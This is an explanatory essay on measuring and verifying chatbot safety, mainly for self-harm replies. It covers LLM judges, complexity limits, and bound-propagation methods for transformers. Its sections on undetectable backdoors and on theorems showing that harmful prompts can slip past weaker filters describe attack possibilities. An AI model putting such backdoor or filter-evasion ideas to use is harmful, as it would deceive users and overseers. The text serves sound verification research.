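The violation rate can depend on whether a classifier judges the beginning of a reply or the finished reply. Suppose the classifier flags the first sentence of 3% of replies but accepts two thirds of those replies once they are finished. The violation rate is then 3% for beginnings and 1% for finished replies. For a chatbot that displays text while generating it, the 3% is arguably the relevant figure, since the user reads the flagged sentence before the rest of the reply arrives.

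Some harmful content is much subtler than instructions for self-harm. Anthropic's policy experts found that Mythos 5.1 tended to validate self-harm implicitly by acknowledging that it can bring relief. The model did this in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, but Anthropic considers such statements undesirable in any context. A word search could hardly distinguish them from a reply that rejects the same idea. The experts also checked whether the model promised that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services, and found that it made no such promise. A rule against that promise is far easier to state precisely than a rule against implicit validation.

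### What a good reply contains

When someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help, without complying. ChatGPT refers people with suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom and to an international directory of helplines elsewhere. A text search can check whether a finished reply names the right service if the specification says how the operator determines the user's country. It takes judgment to decide whether the reply acknowledged the person's feelings. Both requirements are liveness properties, so the oracle can't rule that a reply has failed them until the reply ends.

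A bare "I can't help with that" satisfies the prohibition but none of these positive requirements. It doesn't direct a person in crisis to any help, and someone who has just disclosed something painful may feel dismissed. It also doesn't help the nurse, or a parent who asks how to talk to a child about self-harm.

### From refusal to safe completion

A refusal rule determines only whether the model answers a prompt, and neither choice is good when both the nurse and the person at risk might type the same sentence. Developers have therefore moved towards rules about the content of the reply. All the GPT-5 models use what OpenAI calls safe completion, in which the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and treats the rest with caution. The nurse and the person at risk can then receive the same reply, with warning signs, advice on supporting someone and a crisis line, but no methods.

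Partial answers are harder to judge than refusals, which often use stock phrases. In Anthropic's tests across all 16 policy areas, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful single messages, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In replies framed as harm reduction, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. An oracle that checked for a refusal would have passed these replies. Anthropic grades this test strictly on purpose, and many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged drug use. Anthropic reported a similar fault in Opus 5, whose replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts.

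A specification that only lists prohibitions is inadequate, because a program that refuses every message satisfies it. Such a program would also score 100% on OpenAI's safe completion rate, which measures how often a model's responses and actions stay within its safety policies, if those policies only forbid things. For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic both measure needless refusals separately.

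A fuller specification needs at least three limits:

for every transcript *x* in *R*, P(the oracle flags some beginning of the reply | *x*) ≤ *p*;

for every transcript *x* in *B*, P(the reply is a refusal | *x*) ≤ *q*;

for every transcript *x* in *S*, P(the finished reply names no suitable crisis service | *x*) ≤ *s*.

Here *R* could be every transcript up to a certain length, *B* a list of harmless questions on the same subject, and *S* a list of transcripts in which the user shows signs of risk. A program that refuses everything meets the first limit but fails the other two. All three limits are exact once someone fixes the lists, numbers and oracles. They do not cover warmth or tact, which would need another oracle.

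### When another model is the oracle

People can't read every reply, so developers usually have a language model grade the replies, as OpenAI does for its tests of disallowed content. The grading model makes mistakes, which can outnumber the actual violations when violations are rare.

Suppose that 0.1% of a model's replies are violations, and that the judge misses 2% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. For 100,000 replies, the results would be as follows.

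| | Number of replies | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Good replies | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,097 | 98,903 |

The judge flags about 1.1% of replies as violations, eleven times the true rate, and about 91% of its flags are false. The false flags also obscure progress, since cutting true violations by 90%, to 0.01% of replies, would lower the flagged rate only from 1.10% to 1.01%.

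With known error rates, the developer can correct for them. If *m* is the share of violations that the judge misses and *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

With the numbers above, this gives 0.1% again. But the result is very sensitive to *f*. If the developer estimated *f* at 0.9% instead of 1%, the result would double to 0.2%, and at 1.1% it would fall below zero. Measuring *f* to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 950,000 good replies that people had labelled correctly. Many published evaluations of chatbot safety use fewer than a few hundred prompts.

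False flags also make a test less reliable when one flagged reply is enough to fail it. OpenAI gives simulated attackers multiple attempts to obtain harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, independently each time, a model that never gave harmful help would still fail 63% of tests with 100 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) notes that both the model and the grader have to be robust when there are many attempts.

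A proof removes sampling error but not the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of a model's good replies to a prompt, nobody can prove that the model stays below 0.1% flags on that prompt, even if it never commits a violation. Missed violations can make a model look safer than it is. If a proof shows that the judge flags at most one reply in a million, true violations are limited to about 1.02 in a million only if the judge catches at least 98% of this model's violations. A 98% catch rate measured on a test set doesn't guarantee that, because it is an average over the violations in that set. The model may have learned to avoid the phrases that the judge recognizes, and its remaining violations could then be euphemisms that the judge almost always misses. If the proof shows that the judge never flags anything, the judge misses all the violations that remain.

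The judge must also return the same verdict every time for the same reply. Wadhwa and colleagues accept a language model as an oracle only if it runs deterministically. A certificate would need to identify the judge's exact version and instructions, because changing either would make it a different oracle.

Automated judges can be checked against human experts, but published figures don't always allow the comparison. In 2025, OpenAI reported that mental health experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in challenging mental health conversations (*n* = 677). In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that automated grading scored the new version as 92% compliant with its desired behaviour, and the previous version of GPT-5 as 27% compliant. Neither result confirms the other, because the experts and the automated graders compared the new version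 with different models.

Written grading rules can also be wrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noticed that the harmlessness scores of Anthropic's November 2026 models had slipped somewhat, and suspected that in many of these cases the model was right and the rubric was wrong.

### Measured behaviour in 2026

Developers' tests show a large difference between results for single messages and for conversations. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm both through the programming interface with no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and with the system prompt of the claude.ai chat service. In the conversations, another Claude model played the user, following a persona, objectives and tactics that policy experts wrote. A conversation passed only if Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout.

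| Model and setting | Harmless replies to risky single messages | Conversations appropriate throughout | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 99.30% | 60% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 100% | 94% | 0.45% |
| Claude Opus 5, no system prompt | 99.28% | 69% | 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5, claude.ai | 100% | 90% | 0.45% |

The 60% has a margin of 14 percentage points, so the models' conversation scores are too close to rank. The system prompt's effect on Fable 5.1 is much larger than that margin. This effect matters for verification because the operator can change the prompt without changing the weights, and a proof about the model without a system prompt would describe the configuration that did much worse. When Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled discussions of suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models in some respects, Anthropic relied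 mainly on an update to the claude.ai system prompt to deal with the problem.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it added to ChatGPT in August 2026, on difficult prompts drawn from real use. On self-harm, 93.4% of its replies stayed within policy, about the same as the previous ChatGPT model. In a separate test of standards for users under 18, the figure was 98.7%. In long conversations with simulated hostile users, 90.1% of the model's messages stayed within policy, compared with 96.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI called this drop statistically significant but saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users.

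OpenAI scores individual messages while Anthropic scores whole conversations, so their conversation scores are not directly comparable. If each reply complied independently with probability 90.1%, 35% of ten-reply conversations would be free of violations. With 96.7%, 71% would be. In practice, violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make these percentages higher. Anthropic also assesses whether replies are supportive, while OpenAI's metric covers only content that its policies forbid.

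These scores also don't estimate how often an ordinary user sees a harmful reply. OpenAI built its tests around cases where existing models were falling short, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. Both companies also tested the models without some of the safeguards they use in production. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra does significantly better in conversations where the intent emerges gradually.

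### What the law requires

Laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to provide social or emotional company, focus on the operator's procedures. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of these chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing them from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm must get a notice referring them to a crisis service. Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many of these referrals they made. A New York law in effect since November 2025 requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation and expressions of self-harm, and to give users a similar referral.

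Neither law sets a maximum violation rate or requires a proof. Operators can meet the referral duty with ordinary software around the model, such as a detector that reads the user's messages and triggers a fixed notice. Existing methods could prove that the notice appears whenever the detector fires. The detector may still miss users because of the same euphemisms, languages and gradual disclosures that make the input set hard to define, and a yearly count of referrals leaves out the users it misses.

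## What theory says cannot be checked

The theorems about computation that people sometimes quote as proof that a language model can't be verified at all each depend on assumptions. Most of them rule out a method that works for every model, but leave open whether some method works for the operator's model.

### The number of prompts

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000¹⁶, or about 5 × 10⁸¹, prompts of exactly 16 tokens. Trying every prompt becomes impractical at much shorter lengths. A cluster that checked a million prompts a second would finish the two-token prompts in under five hours, but the three-token prompts would take 66 years and the four-token prompts 8.5 million years.

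*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states a general limit on black-box verifiers, which send prompts and read the answers without access to the weights. In the worst case, a sound black-box verifier needs a number of queries proportional to the number of prompts in the specification. To see why, suppose it approved a model after skipping one prompt. Another model could give the same answers to all the other prompts but print 482913 in reply to the skipped one. The verifier couldn't distinguish the two models, so it would wrongly approve the second.

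This limit doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights, because it can reason about many prompts in one calculation, as Claude's software proofs did for program inputs. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the set of prompts may have a structure that makes it manageable. For example, a template with three blanks and 50 permitted words for each produces only 125,000 prompts.

The number of possible prompts doesn't limit statistical estimates either. If 30,000 prompts drawn at random from some distribution produce no violations, the violation rate for that distribution is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This is true whether the distribution covers a thousand prompts or 5 × 10⁸¹. But the bound applies only to that distribution, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

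### How hard the search is

Access to the weights doesn't make the search easy. In a ReLU network, the only nonlinear operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given linear limits makes such a network produce a forbidden output. Once the pattern of active units is fixed, the network is linear and the rest of the problem is easy, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

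For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. Here the solution is a bad input, and checking it takes one run of the network. The operator wants to prove that no bad input exists. Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt, some safe networks have no short proof of their safety in any proof system.

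Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions through attention. Because the text can vary in length, verification can be harder than for a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. If a transformer accepts exactly the prompts that lead to a violation, proving that it accepts no text verifies that no such prompts exist. They analyzed encoders, which classify text rather than generate it.

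In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) answered the same question for transformers with "hard" attention, in which each position takes information only from the single highest-scoring position. Chatbots instead use softmax to blend information from many positions.

| Type of transformer | Texts considered | Difficulty of deciding whether it accepts any text |
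|---|---|---|
| Encoders with detailed position information (Sälzer and colleagues) | Any length | Undecidable |
| The same encoders | Up to *n* tokens, with *n* written in tally marks | NP-complete |
| The same encoders | Up to *n* tokens, with *n* written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Encoders with a fixed number of bits per value | Any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Hard-attention transformers (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

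"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer of that type. Problems in NEXPTIME can require exponential time even to check a proposed solution, and problems in EXPSPACE can require exponential memory. How *n* is written matters because complexity theory measures difficulty relative to the length of the problem statement. In binary, a limit of a million tokens takes only 20 digits to write, although the text may be a million tokens long.

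How much the last result matters in practice depends on text length. Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed a series of fairly small transformers, numbered by *n*, in which the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For *n* = 5 this is 4.3 billion tokens, far more than a million-token context window can hold. A limit on prompt length therefore excludes these cases, although the bounded problem is still NP-complete or worse. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such large counters and may be easier to verify.

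They also proved that deciding whether two hard-attention transformers accept exactly the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete. Checking noninterference for the alarm code is a similar problem, since it means deciding whether two models trained on different codes always behave identically.

These results apply to algorithms that are both sound and complete. Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability theorem doesn't exclude incomplete methods, such as bound propagation, which may finish without an answer. Worst-case hardness also doesn't show that a particular model is hard to verify. Engineers routinely solve NP-complete problems with huge numbers of variables when they check processor designs, because those problems have a structure that search programs can exploit. These theorems don't establish whether training gives language models a similarly useful structure.

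### Limited and unlimited replies

Generating text token by token adds another difficulty. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey, explains that a single forward pass is fairly limited in what it can compute, but a transformer that can write unlimited intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. This holds even with the softmax attention that chatbots use, if the number of bits per value can grow slowly with the length of the text.

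Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer, whether it will ever disclose a secret. A transformer could simulate a program step by step and print the code 482913 only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a transformer ever prints the code could then also tell whether any given program stops.

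The argument fails if the prompt and reply together must fit into a fixed number of tokens. There are then finitely many prompts and replies, so a computer with enough time could, for each prompt, add up the probabilities of all the replies that reveal the code and compare the total with the permitted limit. The question is therefore decidable in principle, but there are far too many prompts of even 16 tokens to check them all.

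Some software drops the oldest tokens when the window is full and lets the model continue indefinitely. This case is decidable too, because the window can hold only finitely many different texts. The probability that the model eventually prints the code can be found by solving a finite but enormous system of equations. If the model can write to external files and read them back, the analysis has to include those files.

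Every real request has some limit because context windows are finite. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. An operator can also write a smaller limit into the specification, as in the earlier requirement about a reply's first 100 tokens.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a backdoor as an unobtrusive piece of code that gives people with a secret key information or abilities they shouldn't have. A dishonest developer could put one into a client's model and sell the key.

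Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two theorems about backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The first is that if secure digital signatures exist, a developer can give any classifier a backdoor that lets the holder of a key change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers has no feasible way to find even one input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ.

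In the second theorem, the tester also sees the weights and the training data and still can't detect the backdoor. This theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It applies only to a particular training method for simple networks based on random features, so it doesn't show that anyone can put an undetectable backdoor in the weights of a large language model.

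The first theorem implies that a sound, efficient verifier with only query access can't certify that an honest classifier resists small changes to its inputs. Such a verifier can't certify the backdoored classifier, because that classifier doesn't resist them. If it certified the honest one, someone could use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out.

Both theorems describe what a dishonest developer can do, not how often backdoors arise in honest training. An operator who controls the training, including the random numbers it uses, also has information that the tester in the second theorem lacks. The theorems imply that black-box tests of a model from an untrusted developer can't rule out a hidden trigger that makes the model disclose the alarm code.

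### Filters weaker than the model

Many services use a separate filter to block harmful prompts before they reach the model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such filters. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computation to solve. It also assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, has no access to the model's weights during use, and must accept harmless prompts, of which there are very many.

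Under these assumptions, for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from the harmless ones. The harmful prompts make that model produce harmful replies, and they take about as much computation to create as the harmless prompts. The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret.

The theorem shows only that some such model exists, not that every model is like this. Ball and colleagues argue that this is enough for their purpose, because an outside regulator would want a filter that works with any model. For an operator with one particular model, the theorem is much weaker evidence. It doesn't cover a filter that has as much computing power as the model or can inspect the model's internal calculations. It also doesn't apply to a service that accepts only 500 approved questions, because it requires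 a larger variety of harmless prompts. Nor does it rule out certified filters, which have a proved guarantee for a defined set of prompts.

A second theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the reply, even filters that run for longer than the model. It also assumes that judging whether a reply is harmful takes far more computation than the filter or the model has. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that if harm is easy to recognize in a reply, building an output filter is trivial. The assumption fits self-harm poorly, because a reader can usually recognize instructions or encouragement in the text itself. It may fit the alarm code better, because a reply can carry information about the code in a form the filter can't read.

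Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 known attack prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When the same filters screened the models' replies to those prompts, Llama Guard 2 passed 59% to 67%, depending on the model, and ShieldGemma 83% to 90%. These results don't show how many of the replies were harmful, and they don't test the theorem, since a filter can miss an attack prompt simply because its developers trained it badly.

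### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a broader claim in June 2026. Its release *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* announced a proof by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. Guardrails are the rules and software that restrict what an AI system accepts or produces. The release presents the proof as an extension of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

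Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts from a later version of Gödel's result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Take a prompt *x*, a large number *n*, and the statement

"Every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits."

For infinitely many prompts, it is true that no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs the prompt, because there are only finitely many such programs and each outputs at most one prompt. If a checker could prove this for some prompt, a short program could go through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and then output the prompt that the proof was about. That program would have to contain the checker, some fixed instructions and the number *n*. If the fixed parts take 100,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program takes about 100,020 bits. It would then output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million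 bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt.

The argument is correct up to this point, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system produce forbidden information. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output *x*, not about whether *x* is harmful or whether a guardrail would stop it. Vassilev also takes *x* from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrail already blocks every prompt in the argument.

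A simple counterexample is a guardrail that blocks every prompt. It is a finite rule and nothing gets past it, yet each step of Chaitin's argument applies to it. Another counterexample is a guardrail that accepts only 500 prompts, all of which the operator has shown to be safe.

Vassilev's version for finite context windows has an additional problem. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, yet Vassilev takes the checker's inability to prove it as confirmation of the theorem. The theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove, and any sound checker should be unable to prove a false one.

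Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan considers a record of one interaction, consisting of the input, the output and the policy, and proves that for large *n* no fixed verifier can prove the combined statement

"The output complies with the policy, and the record's complexity is greater than *n*."

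By Chaitin's theorem, a fixed verifier can't prove that any record's complexity exceeds a certain bound, so it can't prove that a record both complies with the policy and exceeds that bound, whatever the policy is. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove compliance without proving complexity. If the policy is that a reply must not contain 482913, a text search can check any finite reply, however complex the record is.

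Vassilev's conclusion may still be true of the guardrails that companies use, even if the disputed step is wrong, because human language is ambiguous and attackers have repeatedly found ways around finite sets of rules. The practical advice in the NIST release doesn't depend on that step either. It is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails when one turns up, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

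Even a valid proof that bad prompts exist would not show how common they are or how hard they are to find. Suppose one in a trillion 16-token prompts leads to a violation. There would be about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bad prompts, but someone trying a thousand random prompts a second would need about 32 years on average to find the first. A clever attacker might find one much sooner, while a person in distress might never come across one in ordinary use. Vassilev also notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts. The stated goal in the NIST release is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

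### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers also disagree about whether proofs could ever show that an AI system is safe in the world, not just that its output meets a rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm rather than a proof that no harm will occur.

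The hardness theorems concern algorithms that must handle every possible system. They are a smaller obstacle to this programme than they might seem, because a developer can choose a design that is easy to verify and refuse to run any system that lacks a proof.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, so its practical value depends on how accurately those symbols describe the real world. Dickson argues that nobody has accurate enough models of the systems that matter most, such as the human body, or could collect enough data about their current state. Dickson doesn't expect advances in AI to remove these limits in the near term. Even with a good proof, people would have to keep physically inspecting the machine in use to confirm that it is the one the proof describes.

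The strength of Dickson's objection depends on the specification. A rule that replies must not contain 482913, or must not contain flagged phrases in self-harm conversations, concerns only text, so verifying it requires no model of the world beyond the machine. But a guarantee that no reply will ever contribute to a person harming themselves would require a mathematical model of how people in distress respond to what they read. The objection seems decisive against such a guarantee, at least for now.

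Some supporters of formal methods accept much of this criticism and make a narrower case. They would verify the ordinary software around a model, such as the programs that control remote access to computers. They don't try to prove anything about the model's weights, because they consider this impractical for large models. They also propose a system in which an AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. The specification may still be wrong, and information may escape through side channels, physical effects such as timing that the specification leaves out. They therefore treat proofs as one layer of protection among several.

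For the self-harm requests, the operator could use this approach to prove that the service never displays a reply before a filter has approved it, but not that the filter's decisions are correct. For the alarm code, the operator would keep the code out of the training data and store it in a separate program with verified access rules. If the model has already learned the code, the operator still has to analyze the weights.

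## Static analysis of the computation graph

The computation graph of a language model represents its forward pass as a network of elementary operations and the numbers passed between them, much like a compiler's intermediate representation of a program. Static analysis draws conclusions from the graph without running the model on individual prompts. Its main technique, bound propagation, takes a range of possible inputs and calculates a range that must contain every output those inputs can produce. Structural checks are much simpler and examine which operations the graph contains and how they connect.

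### Carrying intervals through the graph

The simplest form of bound propagation gives every number in the graph a lower and an upper limit. If *x* lies in [1, 2] and *y* in [3, 5], then *x* + *y* lies in [4, 7], *x* − *y* in [−4, −1] and *xy* in [3, 10]. Applying these rules node by node from the input to the output takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The method is sound, meaning that no input in the starting range can produce an output outside the final interval.

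The final interval is often far too wide, because the rules do not account for how numbers depend on each other. Suppose that *x* lies in [0, 1] and the graph calculates *a* = 2*x*, *b* = *x* and then *a* − *b*. The result is *x*, so it lies in [0, 1]. But the interval rules use only the ranges of *a* and *b*, which are [0, 2] and [0, 1], and give [−1, 2] for the difference.

This problem arises throughout attention. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position in the text, a head calculates a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, from every position it can read. Each comparison multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of a third set of numbers, called the values.

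Take a head that reads two positions with values 2 and 1, and suppose that the first score lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the second in [−0.1, 0.1]. The first weight depends only on the difference between the scores:

*w*₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))).

The difference lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so *w*₁ lies between 0.690 and 0.769. Since *w*₂ = 1 − *w*₁, the output 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ equals 1 + *w*₁, and its true range is [1.69, 1.77].

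Interval arithmetic treats the two weights as independent. The second weight lies between 0.231 and 0.310, so the upper limit becomes 2 × 0.769 + 0.310 = 1.85 and the lower limit 2 × 0.690 + 0.231 = 1.61. The interval [1.61, 1.85] is three times as wide as the true range. To reach 1.85, the weights would have to add up to 1.08, but softmax weights always add up to 1. If the analysis also treats the exponentials, their sum and the divisions inside softmax separately, the interval widens to [1.42, 2.11]. This is almost nine times as wide as the true range, and its upper limit is greater than either of the values being averaged.

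### How the slack grows with depth

The analysis must treat every number in [1.61, 1.85] as a possible input to the next layer, whose calculation widens the range again. If each layer tripled the width, the interval would be 729 times too wide after six layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers, so its final interval would be about 530,000 times too wide.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, measured a much faster deterioration. They developed the first verification method for transformers and tested it on small models that classify sentences as positive or negative. Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Shi and colleagues let one word's embedding move in any direction and calculated the certified radius, the largest distance for which they could prove the classification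 stays the same. They also replaced the word with every other word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the classification. The averages for models trained on Yelp reviews were:

| Layers | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
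| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The distance to the nearest harmful replacement hardly changed with depth, so the deeper models were probably not much more fragile. Most of the decline in the certified radii seems to come from the methods. The second layer cut the radius by a factor of about 1,400 with intervals, but by a factor of about three with the linear bounds that Shi and colleagues proposed.

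### Linear bounds and zonotopes

Linear relaxation bounds each number above and below by linear functions of earlier numbers, which preserves some of the dependence between them. The verifier starts at the output and replaces each number by its bound in terms of the previous layer, until only the input is left. For an upper bound, it substitutes the upper bound of every number with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every number with a negative one. In the example with *a* = 2*x* and *b* = *x*, the substitution gives 2*x* − *x* = *x*, which removes the excess width. The largest value of a linear function over a ball is easy to calculate. For Euclidean distance, it is the value at the centre plus the radius times the Euclidean norm of the coefficients. CROWN, a widely used family of verifiers, works this way.

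The analysis bounds a curved function between two straight lines, one above and one below. For score differences between 0.8 and 1.2, the first attention weight curves gently. The chord between the curve's endpoints lies below it, and the tangent at 1 lies above it. If the analysis bounds both weights by lines in the same score difference and then adds them up, the output lies in [1.688, 1.772]. This interval is only 7% wider than the true range, even though the analysis bounds each weight separately.

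A zonotope keeps track of dependence with shared unknowns. Let ε be any number between −1 and 1, and write the weights as

*w*₁ = 0.729 + 0.039ε and *w*₂ = 0.271 − 0.039ε.

The output is then 1.729 + 0.039ε, which gives the true range [1.69, 1.77]. The opposite signs cancel part of the uncertainty, whereas interval arithmetic would add the uncertainties together. In a real network the cancellation is only partial, because each approximated operation adds a new unknown to cover its error.

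Zonotopes also can't represent multiplication exactly. Multiplying two of their expressions creates products of unknowns, which an ordinary zonotope has to replace with new unknowns. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses constrained polynomial zonotopes, which can keep these products. They represent the multiplication of queries and keys exactly in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. In GPT-2, layer normalization comes before this multiplication and adds an error term, because it divides each list of numbers by a measure of the list's spread. Softmax still needs an approximation in both models, but the method can require the attention weights to sum to one.

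Exact solvers avoid approximation errors for simpler networks but are much harder to apply to standard transformers because, as *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains, linear arithmetic can't exactly encode the exponentials and divisions in softmax and layer normalization. The paper instead calculates a certified radius by bound propagation and then searches for an attack, meaning an input that violates the property. The true radius must lie between the certified radius and the distance at which the attack succeeds. The certificate is tight if the gap between these two values is small, but a large gap means that either the bound is loose or the attack is weak.

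### Multiplying two unknowns

A query and a key both depend on the prompt, so each attention score is a sum of products of two unknown numbers. If *q* and *k* both lie between 0 and 1, their product can't exceed either of them, so *q* and *k* are both linear upper bounds on it. Shi and colleagues always used *q*, even when *k* is much closer, as when *q* = 0.9, *k* = 0.2 and the product is 0.18. The smaller of the two is always at least as good a bound, but it isn't a linear function, and tracking both possibilities for every product would take exponentially more time.

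Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to combine the bounds. The smaller of *q* and *k* can be written as

min(*q*, *k*) = *q* − ReLU(*q* − *k*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Verifiers for simpler networks already bound ReLU(*x*) from below by α*x*, for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting this bound gives the linear upper bound (1 − α)*q* + α*k*. A different α can be chosen for each product, and an optimizer like those used in training adjusts them all until the proof succeeds. Every choice of α is sound, so poor tuning can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one.

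*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derives the same mixture in a different way. Averaged over all *q* and *k* between 0 and 1, every mixture overestimates the product by exactly 0.25, so none is better on average. But a proof depends on the error at the network's own worst input, which nobody knows in advance. Tuning α during the proof can reduce the error there.

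Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers, with up to six layers in the standard models and four in TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model. In each of 1,400 tasks, they moved the embedding of one word. In six-layer models, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large as with the method of Shi and colleagues. Finding it took an average of 16 minutes for six-layer models trained on film reviews, compared with 11 seconds for the older method. A faster version, which chooses between the two bounds by a fixed rule, took about 13 seconds and increased the radius by a factor of up to 1.8.

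Huang and colleagues report smaller gains. In three-layer models, tuning raised the average certified radius by 9% on Yelp reviews and 3% on film reviews. A single check at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds, and each search for the largest radius needed about 15 checks. They also note that Bonaert and colleagues' earlier zonotope method for transformers (2021) was considerably faster than Shi and colleagues' method but didn't give better verification results.

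### Getting through softmax

Softmax makes every weight depend on every score, but its worst case is easy to find once the score intervals are known. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) proved in *Vertex-Softmax* that the lowest weighted average occurs with each score at one end of its interval. If the n positions are sorted by value, only n + 1 combinations need checking. Each combination sets the scores of the k lowest-valued positions to their upper ends and the rest to their lower ends, for k from 0 to n. In the example with two positions, the three candidates are 1.731, 1.690 and 1.731, so the exact lower limit is 1.690.

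No sound method that uses only the score intervals can give a tighter limit, but the limit may still be loose because the scores may not vary independently. If both scores in the example always rose and fell together by the same amount, their difference would stay at 1 and the output would always be 1.73. The intervals do not record how the scores vary together, so a method would need more information to use this fact.

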